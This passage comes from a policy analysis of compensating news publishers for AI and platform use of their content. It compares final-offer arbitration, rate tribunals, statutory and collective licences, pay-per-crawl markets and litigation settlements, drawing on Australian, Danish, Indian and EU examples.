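The Australian hiring looks like evidence against this, but the contracts are secret, so the payments may not have been lump sums. The ABC is also a public broadcaster that had promised to hire, while the publisher in the model only wants profit. The model also leaves out publishers that would like to hire but lack the cash or the security, which was roughly Guardian Australia's position. A lump sum can therefore increase reporting at a publisher that already wants to do more of it, but it gives other publishers no reason to do more.

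The platform in the model may pay something without any law. More news brings it more users, but also makes the publisher a stronger rival for advertising, which forces the platform to lower its prices. The balance depends on the "zero-click value", the share of an article's value that readers get from a snippet or an AI summary without visiting the publisher's site. The platform pays voluntarily only if

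zero-click value > 1 − (value of an advertisement on the platform ÷ twice its value on the news site)

If an advertisement is worth 1.5 times as much on the platform, the platform pays only if the zero-click value is above 25 per cent. If the advertisement is worth more than twice as much there, the platform always pays something.

The voluntary rate is always too low for society, because the platform ignores what readers and advertisers gain from better news. A law can raise it, but above a certain rate the platform earns more by dropping news. In the simplest version of the model, that limit is exactly twice the voluntary rate, because the platform's profit rises and falls symmetrically around its preferred rate. Suppose a platform would choose to pay A$50,000 for each extra journalist, and the publisher would hire 20 at that rate. The platform would keep carrying news at rates up to A$100,000,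 at which the publisher would hire 40. The total payment would rise from A$1m to A$4m. The best rate for society is higher still, so in the model no law can reach it while the platform is free to drop news.

Better AI summaries can leave readers worse off. Suppose that a reader values a full article at 10 and that the advertisements on the news site annoy them by 2. If a summary provides 70 per cent of the article's value, visiting the site adds 3, which outweighs the annoyance, so the reader visits and ends up with 8. If the summary improves to 85 per cent, a visit adds only 1.5, so the reader stops visiting. The publisher then loses advertising income and cuts its reporting. If this halves the article's value to 5, the reader gets 85 per cent of 5, or 4.25, from the summary. These figures are invented, but the mechanism comes from Sandrini and Somogyi, who consider it especially relevant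 to AI Overviews.

The model uses no data and assumes all readers have the same taste for news. It also leaves out bargaining, so it cannot compare final-offer with conventional arbitration. There is little evidence on how platforms behaved. Sandrini and Somogyi cite a 2023 study by Freimane of Google News results from Australia and other English-speaking countries. After the code, Google seemed to show fewer local publishers and more international ones that the code did not cover, so a publisher could be paid by Google and still lose readers.

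### AI deals made without compulsory arbitration

AI developers have mostly signed content deals under the threat of copyright suits. In October 2026 OpenAI had about 20 licensing deals with publishers and faced a similar number of active lawsuits, according to Tobitt (2026) in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. By June, publishers had also brought around six cases against the AI search company Perplexity, the most recent from CNN, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

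Publishers often both sue AI companies and sign licensing deals with them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Perplexity but licenses its work to Amazon. That deal lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on the articles. The Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial deal.

News Corp has the largest reported prices. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay it $250m over five years, and Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $50m a year to use its content in AI products. Together, the deals could bring in $100m a year. Rob Kelly, a former content-licensing executive who tracks these deals, argues that such income is almost all profit (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). His list has reached 99 deals, but it covers more than news licences, including the review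 site Yelp and the New York Times's broader agreement with Google.

An Australian platform that signed News Corp reduced the threat from every publisher, because a single designation by the Treasurer would cover them all. An AI developer that signs News Corp can still be sued by the New York Times. The threat of lawsuits should therefore spread deals more widely among owners able to sue, but it does nothing for the rest. Kelly describes a squeeze on mid-sized publishers. Big publishers have lawyers, and small ones mostly want AI services to help readers find them, but mid-sized ones have neither advantage.

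History suggests that owners without an enforceable right are paid little. In the late nineteenth century, American copyright law did not protect British authors, but some American publishers paid them anyway. Sandrini and Somogyi cite Liebowitz's finding that these payments were minimal and lower than what protected American authors received.

The uses that developers pay for are also changing. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of announced deals in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in 40 to 50 per cent. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because a deal can include training without emphasising it. A shift away from training still makes sense because, as Pachal (2026) points out in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, nobody wants to pay for training that a court might soon declare free. The US Justice Department told the court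 that training is fair use, but conceded that an AI output that reproduces an original work may not be.

Payment at the time of the answer takes several forms. Amazon's deal with Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, pays according to use. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in the answer that lets users request quotes from businesses such as plumbers. Google's first AI deals with publishers, announced in December 2025, do not mention licensing. Google describes them as extensions of existing partnerships, most of which come under News Showcase.

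It is hard to tell whether large deals are slowing. Tobitt wrote in June that the list of deals was still growing regularly, and News Corp's contract with Meta could pay as much per year as its older one with OpenAI. In October, however, Pachal saw only "a few licensing deals here and there" and little interest among AI companies in buying content as they use it. None of these trackers publishes the total value of new deals by year, so the claim that money is drying up is unproven. But more deals now clearly lack a fixed price that outsiders could compare.

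Developers also buy pages from data brokers, a market worth about $1bn by one estimate that Pachal cites. Very little of that money reaches publishers.

### Publisher coalitions

The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, or SPUR, in February 2026. By October it had added more than 40 members, including the New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic. It aims to agree common standards for AI licences, and its members want fair payment terms.

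SPUR members agree on standards but negotiate their own fees, whereas Country Press Australia bargained for a joint price. A small newspaper that joins SPUR therefore does not gain the New York Times's bargaining power, but it could gain standard clauses on attribution or usage reports that it could not have afforded to draft. An arbitrator could also use such clauses as evidence of industry norms, provided developers had accepted them in real contracts.

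Collective licensing, where one organisation sells rights for many owners, is less advanced. Kelly discusses RSL, a protocol meant to support it, and ProRata, a company that has signed up publishers for AI answers. As far as he knew in September, ProRata had not yet paid them.

### How the Australian and AI deals compare

| | Australian deals from 2020 | AI licensing deals |
|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Designation, followed by arbitration | Copyright suits |
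| Who signed | Most major groups; many small publishers with Google, fewer with Meta | Mainly large publishers, as far as the trackers show |
| Form of payment | Secret | Annual sums, payment per use, or business leads |
| Duration | 3 to 5 years where known | 5 years for News Corp and OpenAI; seldom reported |
| Secrecy | Strict; only totals estimated | A few prices reported, most contracts secret |

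The Australian deals extended to smaller publishers than the AI deals have. The threat of designation is a plausible reason, because the Treasurer could consider all of a platform's deals when deciding whether to designate it. But the table compares one country's news industry with deals from around the world. AI licensing is also newer, and the trackers probably undercount small publishers' deals because they get less press coverage.

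### What a final-offer rule would probably change

No AI licence appears to have been signed under the threat of final-offer arbitration, so the effects below are inferences from the Australian deals and the standard model.

Who gets a deal would depend most on who can start a case. If a minister had to designate a developer before arbitration could begin, as in Australia, the developer would sign enough influential publishers to satisfy the minister and could ignore the others. If any owner could start arbitration, as the Council of Europe proposes, a deal with News Corp would not protect the developer from cases brought by other owners. The number of deals would then depend on how many owners could afford a hearing.

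Local sites whose claims are worth less than a hearing costs would still have to file as a group. Mid-sized publishers would probably gain the most from a right to file alone, since their claims are large enough for a hearing but they can't afford years in an American court.

A right to conventional arbitration would bring in the same owners, so none of this depends on the final-offer form. The form has more effect on the price. In the earlier model, a cautious side asked for less and settled for less, and a small newspaper that files alone has good reason to be cautious. A group is in a better position because a loss costs each member less.

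Arbitration would also let the law require deals with more owners. Sims argues that Australia could not require platforms to make deals with every publisher under its new levy, because publishers could then demand very high payments and nobody could settle the dispute. An arbitrator would limit those demands, and final-offer arbitration would probably limit them more than conventional arbitration.

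Developers would have even more reason to hide their prices if an arbitrator could use one contract to judge another. They might combine training, grounding, software and promised traffic in a single payment so that nobody could price any part separately. A scheme could require every deal to state separate prices for training and grounding, but some developers would then pay less in open contracts because a low stated price would help them in later cases.

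The shift towards grounding would probably speed up if the scheme covered only grounding, as the Danish pilot might. Developers could then ask for training rights as part of a grounding settlement, and a small publisher without a lawyer might grant them without extra payment. If the scheme covered both uses and required the arbitrator to assume that training needs a licence, payments for training would become more common again, at least for owners with large archives.

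More money for publishers would not necessarily lead to more news. In Sandrini and Somogyi's model, news increases only if the payment rises with the amount the publisher produces, but a developer would want to pay for the articles it uses, which may come from the archive. A collective organisation could charge the developer for each use but give members with more journalists a larger share of the money.

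## Choosing between final-offer arbitration and the alternatives

A mid-sized publisher that can't afford a lawsuit needs a right to start a case more than the final-offer format. Governments, owners and courts are already using or planning five other ways to set terms: a tribunal that sets its own rate, a statutory licence with a fixed royalty, collective licensing, private markets backed by technical controls, and lawsuits that end in a settlement.

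### A tribunal that sets its own rate

A rate-setting tribunal works like a conventional arbitrator, but it is permanent and its rate usually applies to a whole industry. In the United States, the three judges of the Copyright Royalty Board decide every five years what music streaming services pay songwriters and their publishers. The services may use any released song without asking permission, so only the price is in dispute.

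The rate for 2018 to 2022 took more than seven years to settle. The case opened in January 2016, and two years later the judges announced that the main rate would rise in steps from 10.5 to 15.1 per cent of a service's revenue. Streaming services appealed, and in August 2020 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, partly because the judges had not given the parties fair notice of the rate structure they adopted. The judges published their final revision in August 2023, seven months after the rate period had ended.

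A final-offer arbitrator must choose one of the parties' offers, so it can't surprise them with a rate neither proposed. A tribunal's advantage is accuracy, because it can set its own figure, as New Jersey's conventional arbitrators could. Songwriters also get the tribunal's rate without bringing a case themselves, and a tribunal for AI licensing could do the same for local newspapers by setting one rate for the whole press. But an AI developer can drop a newspaper it finds too expensive, whereas a streaming service needs nearly all the popular songs.

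### A statutory licence with a fixed royalty

Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use even if the owner objects, and every user pays on the same terms. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed such a licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and would owe royalties once they earned money from the model. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, possibly as a percentage of global revenue. One central body would collect the money for the organisations that represent owners, and owners outside those organisations could claim a share by registering their works.

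The government released the proposal for public comment, so it had no legal force. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted a text and data mining exception that let copyright owners opt out.

The Indian design avoids the hardest part of valuing training, which is working out what one article contributed to a model. The government committee only has to choose a percentage, which it can change later. But charging a share of global revenue would give developers a strong reason to leave India. At a rate of 1 per cent, a developer that earns 5 per cent of its revenue in India would owe the equivalent of 20 per cent of its Indian revenue. If its profit margin there were lower than that, it would do better to close the service.

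The legal scholar Giuseppe Colangelo, in *News publishers, digital platforms, and bargaining codes*, describes a Spanish law that imposed a fee for using press extracts and did not let publishers waive or negotiate it. Google News shut down in Spain in 2014 in response to the law.

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, proposes a European licence that avoids the Indian problem by charging a percentage of EU revenue only. Open Future consulted two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, while designing it. Any company selling access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay into one EU fund, wherever the training took place. In return, owners could no longer opt such content out of training, but they could still license anything behind a paywall. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders, and a fixed share to libraries,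 public broadcasters and others who maintain open content. The proposal does not cover grounding, so it could operate alongside arbitration over access to fresh articles.

### Collective licensing

Denmark approved its first extended collective licence for AI uses on 8 December 2025, as Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*. An ordinary collective licence covers only copyright owners who have joined the organisation that sells it. An extended one also covers owners who haven't joined, unless they opt out, so a school can buy one licence without tracing every author.

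The organisation Tekst & Node runs the licence, which covers the use of literary works in AI tools for internal purposes, such as teaching in primary schools or work inside a company. It doesn't let OpenAI train a public model on Danish books or use them in ChatGPT's answers.

The extended licence changes what happens to owners who do nothing. It entitles them to a share of the fees, whereas the mining exception lets others analyse their works without paying or reporting it. An owner who wants neither has to opt out of each separately.

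In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency planned to launch a collective licence in 2026 for training generative AI on text. This licence is closer to what developers need, but it covers only copyright owners who opt in.

Collective licences reach small rights owners at low cost, but can pay them very little. News Media Europe's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on Copyright* (2026) cites an estimate by a network of press licensing organisations for a country of five million people. Publishers there who bargained together might earn €1.25m a year from agreements with Google and Microsoft under the press publishers' right. Shared among a thousand titles, that is €1,250 each, or about €1,000 after costs.

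A collective organisation also can't make a developer buy a licence. DPCMO represents nearly the whole Danish press, and OpenAI still refused its group licence. The resolution by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe therefore treats collective licensing and arbitration as complementary. It asks states to support collective licensing and to base fair payment on an independent valuation where owners can't get access to the data, then calls for final-offer arbitration.

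### Private markets backed by technical controls

A website can also try to sell access directly and block anyone who doesn't pay. Cloudflare introduced a system for this in July 2025, a year before its move towards payment per use. The site owner can let an AI bot in, block it, or set a price per page. A bot that requests a priced page receives the price instead of the page. If the bot's operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site owner. The British government is also setting up a licensing marketplace for digitised cultural works, the Creative Content Exchange, according to Currier.

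With posted prices, the seller names a price and the buyer takes it or goes elsewhere, so no official has to estimate anything. A small site can join as easily as a large one, but it may earn very little. The broker Exa charges $1 per 1,000 pages. At that rate, a local news site whose pages AI bots request 100,000 times a month would earn $100.

The market also depends on publishers being able to block AI crawlers. Most publishers rely partly on robots.txt, a file of instructions that bots can ignore, and News Media Europe cites a Dutch trade association's study that found AI crawlers ignored it entirely. Some websites also republish paywalled articles, so a developer can collect the text without visiting the publisher's site. Technical controls therefore protect new articles better than old ones. They don't help with Google's search engine unless a rule like Britain's lets publishers refuse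 AI uses without losing their place in the results.

### Litigation that ends in a settlement

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle authors' claims over its library of pirated books. The settlement list has about 482,000 works, or about $3,100 per book. If lawyers' fees and costs took a fifth and the author and publisher split the rest evenly, each would get about $1,240.

Anthropic's settlement of about $3,100 per book had more to do with the law on damages than with the value of a book to a model. American courts can award from $750 for each infringed work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. On 482,000 works, Anthropic could have owed between about $360m and $72bn, so it had a strong reason to settle. The judge's fair-use ruling covered printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned. If a new copy costs $20, Anthropic paid about 155 times what it would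 have cost to buy each book. An arbitrator could learn little about the price of a training licence from either the settlement or the price of a copy.

The settlement price also couldn't apply to everything a model learns from. At $3,100 each, a billion works would cost $3.1 trillion.

The class action let owners on the list claim their share without hiring a lawyer. But Anthropic had downloaded about seven million copies, and even allowing for duplicates, the list left out many books. One condition for inclusion was timely registration with the US Copyright Office. European publishers often have no reason to register, although News Media Europe notes that the case revealed their books were among those Anthropic had used. The settlement covers past copying and grants no licence for future training.

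The authors reached their deal 13 months after suing. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and publishers in that litigation were still waiting for a fair use ruling almost three years later.

### The same questions for each method

| Method | Who finds the price? | How does it cope with uncertain value? | Can small owners use it? | How fast is it? | Can the buyer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
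| Final-offer arbitration | Each side names a figure and the arbitrator picks one | Badly: the offers are far apart and there is no compromise | In a group, or with protection from costs | 5 to 9 months in the Danish and Australian designs | Yes |
| Tribunal rate | Judges, after hearing both sides | Better: they can choose a figure in between | Yes, if the rate covers the industry | Over 7 years in the streaming case | Yes |
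| Statutory licence | A government committee | One rate for all, open to revision | Yes, once they register | Slow to enact, then automatic | Only by leaving the market |
| Collective licence | The organisation and willing buyers | Averages over many works | Yes, often for small sums | As fast as the buyer wants | Yes, or it can refuse to sign |
| Private market | The seller, if a buyer accepts | Prices can change at any time | Yes, with little bargaining power | Immediate | Yes |
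| Litigation and settlement | The parties, guided by possible damages | Legal risk outweighs value | In a class action, rarely alone | 13 months to several years | Not from debts for past copying |

A developer that refuses to negotiate can ignore a collective licence or a private market. A lawsuit can make it pay only if the owner can prove infringement. Arbitration, a tribunal and a statutory licence don't require that proof if the law creates a separate duty to pay.

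Arbitration is faster than a tribunal mainly because its rules set deadlines. A tribunal with a nine-month limit and the power to order interim payments could be nearly as fast, and it could set a rate between the two sides' figures. Such a tribunal might well be better for a first dispute with no comparable prices. Final-offer arbitration would still bring the two sides' figures closer together and give the decision-maker less power over the result.

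### Price regulation under another name

*Imposed Final Offer Arbitration* (Albrecht 2022) argues against the American news bill by comparing it to regulating the price of corn. If a government sets the price at $6 a bushel, economists call that price regulation, and it still is if a farmer asks the government for $6.50 and gets it. Albrecht thinks the same is true if the buyer also submits a figure and the government picks one of the two, because the loser agreed to neither the price nor the procedure. Baseball players and club owners did agree to their system, and players can still strike and owners can still lock them out.

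Albrecht, an economist, accepts that final-offer arbitration is better than other kinds of arbitration because it avoids splitting the difference. He doesn't oppose all regulation, but he wants the method's supporters to defend it as price regulation.

He also argues that forced offers carry no information about value. A price that both sides accept freely shows that the buyer values the goods more than the seller does. But if Facebook is forced to make an offer to a news site, it may offer a penny per visit only because it fears the arbitrator would otherwise choose the site's figure of two pennies. The standard model supports him, because each side's best offer depends on what the arbitrator is likely to prefer and not on what the content is worth to either side. An award is therefore weak evidence of market value, and later arbitrators shouldn't treat it as a freely agreed price.

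The comparison with a free market fits AI licensing less well. A newspaper whose archive a developer copied without asking didn't agree to the price or the procedure either. Any payment it gets afterwards depends on its chances in court and whether it can afford to sue. Albrecht's objection also assumes that the buyer can't leave, since the American bill would have made platforms carry the content. A developer that can stop using the articles after an award still has a choice. The objection becomes stronger if lawmakers require developers to keep using the articles.

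Supporters reply that arbitration corrects unequal bargaining power and leaves officials less discretion than price regulation would. Caffarra and Crawford made this case for the Australian code. The arbitrator chooses between the two figures the parties submit, whereas a regulator could set any figure.

That reply is right about the choice of figure, but officials still make other important decisions. Australia's Treasurer decided which companies the code would cover. Under the Danish draft, the minister would appoint the arbitrator and could submit a third proposal.

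Italy gives officials more discretion. Under a 2021 law, a publisher and an online service that can't agree on payment for press articles can ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, to decide within 60 days. AGCOM picks whichever proposal meets its published criteria, or sets its own figure if neither does. This protects both sides from an unreasonable award, but gives AGCOM much of the power to set prices. It also weakens the pressure to be moderate, because a side that expects AGCOM to reject both proposals risks little by submitting an extreme one.

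### Whether platforms free-ride on publishers

Colangelo questions whether platforms should pay publishers at all. Bargaining codes assume that platforms profit from news they didn't pay for while publishers lose readers. He points out that some people read the extract instead of visiting the publisher, while links and extracts lead others to articles they would never have seen. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and he lists five studies from Spain, Germany, Brazil and the United States that found no free-riding.

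Two of the studies examined the closure of Google News in Spain. After it closed, people read less news overall, and small publishers suffered most, which suggests that the service had been bringing readers to newspapers rather than taking them away. Another study looked at seven weeks in which Google News carried no Associated Press stories, and also found that aggregators and news sites helped each other. Colangelo suggests that if publishers benefit enough from visits from aggregators, they might even owe the platforms money.

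He did this work for the International Center for Law & Economics, which receives money from companies on both sides of the debate. The evidence is still good reason to doubt that platforms should pay for links. It applies much less to AI answers, because the benefit in these studies came from readers who clicked through.

News Media Europe, which lobbies for publishers, cites market research from Spain in which only one AI session in 434 led to a visit to a publisher's site. A Danish analysis of almost 1.8 billion internet sessions found no visits from Google's AI service. In the same analysis, Google accounted for about 13 per cent of all traffic to Danish media, and up to 24 per cent for some local and regional outlets. These figures show that AI answers bring publishers too few readers to make up for any they take away, but not how many of the users would otherwise have visited a newspaper.

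Training an AI model on publishers' work sends them no readers, so the studies can't be used to settle whether developers should pay for that use. But Colangelo's argument supports the Australian rule that arbitrators must consider what the publisher gains as well as what the platform gains. If an AI assistant sends a newspaper many readers, the fee should be lower.

### The European Commission's planned initiative

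The European Commission may soon propose EU-wide rules for some of these disputes. On 13 May 2026 it published a call for evidence on a "targeted initiative" on copyright to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI developers to get content. One option is "facilitating licensing through mediation or arbitration", according to *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by Paul Keller of Open Future. The phrase leaves open whether arbitration would be compulsory, who could start it and whether the arbitrator would have to choose between final offers. The Commission could also act without legislation, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality*.

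In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to explore ways of making licences easier to conclude, with payment that respects a work's market value, but it doesn't mention any way of settling disputes. A 2025 paper from the Council of the EU, where national governments meet, named mediation as one way to help copyright owners and developers reach agreements. Mediation alone would not have changed anything in Denmark, where OpenAI stayed away.

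Keller thinks arbitration makes sense only for traceable uses such as grounding. For training, he expects it either to turn into a blanket licence or to become unworkable, because no one can measure what a single work contributed. He is right about single works, but an arbitrator could still choose between two fees for a whole country's press. That would be close to the blanket licence he describes.

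In Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), Keller also counted the 432 responses to the Commission, using a language model to sort them, so the numbers are approximate.

| Preferred way to pay owners | Responses |
|---|---|
| Direct licensing in the market | 125 |
| Licensing through collective organisations | 76 |
| Prior consent from the owner | 49 |
| No new payment mechanism | 40 |
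| A levy on AI providers | 7 |

Rights holders sent 241 of the responses and the technology industry only 33, so the count is a better guide to what owners want than to what developers would accept. It has no separate category for arbitration. The most common demand, made in 185 responses, was for developers to disclose which works they had trained on. An arbitrator would need the same information.

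News Media Europe asks for arbitration, especially over payment and against large technology companies. It wants individual publishers to be able to request it and strongly opposes any scheme that would force them to license their content. Its position is closer to the Australian code than to the Danish draft, under which either side could invoke arbitration.

A second consultation, open from 29 September to 3 November 2026, covered the use of protected content in AI, among other topics (European Commission, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*). Two weeks after it closed, Germany and ten other EU countries called for new copyright rules (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). MLex expects a possible proposal in early 2027 (*Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU*, 2026), while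 the Greek copyright office, OPI, says only that it should come during that year (*European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*).

The EU's last copyright directive took almost five years from the Commission's proposal in September 2016 to the deadline for national laws in June 2021. At the same pace, a directive proposed in early 2027 would take effect in late 2031. Danish publishers who want an arbitrator before then would need a national law.
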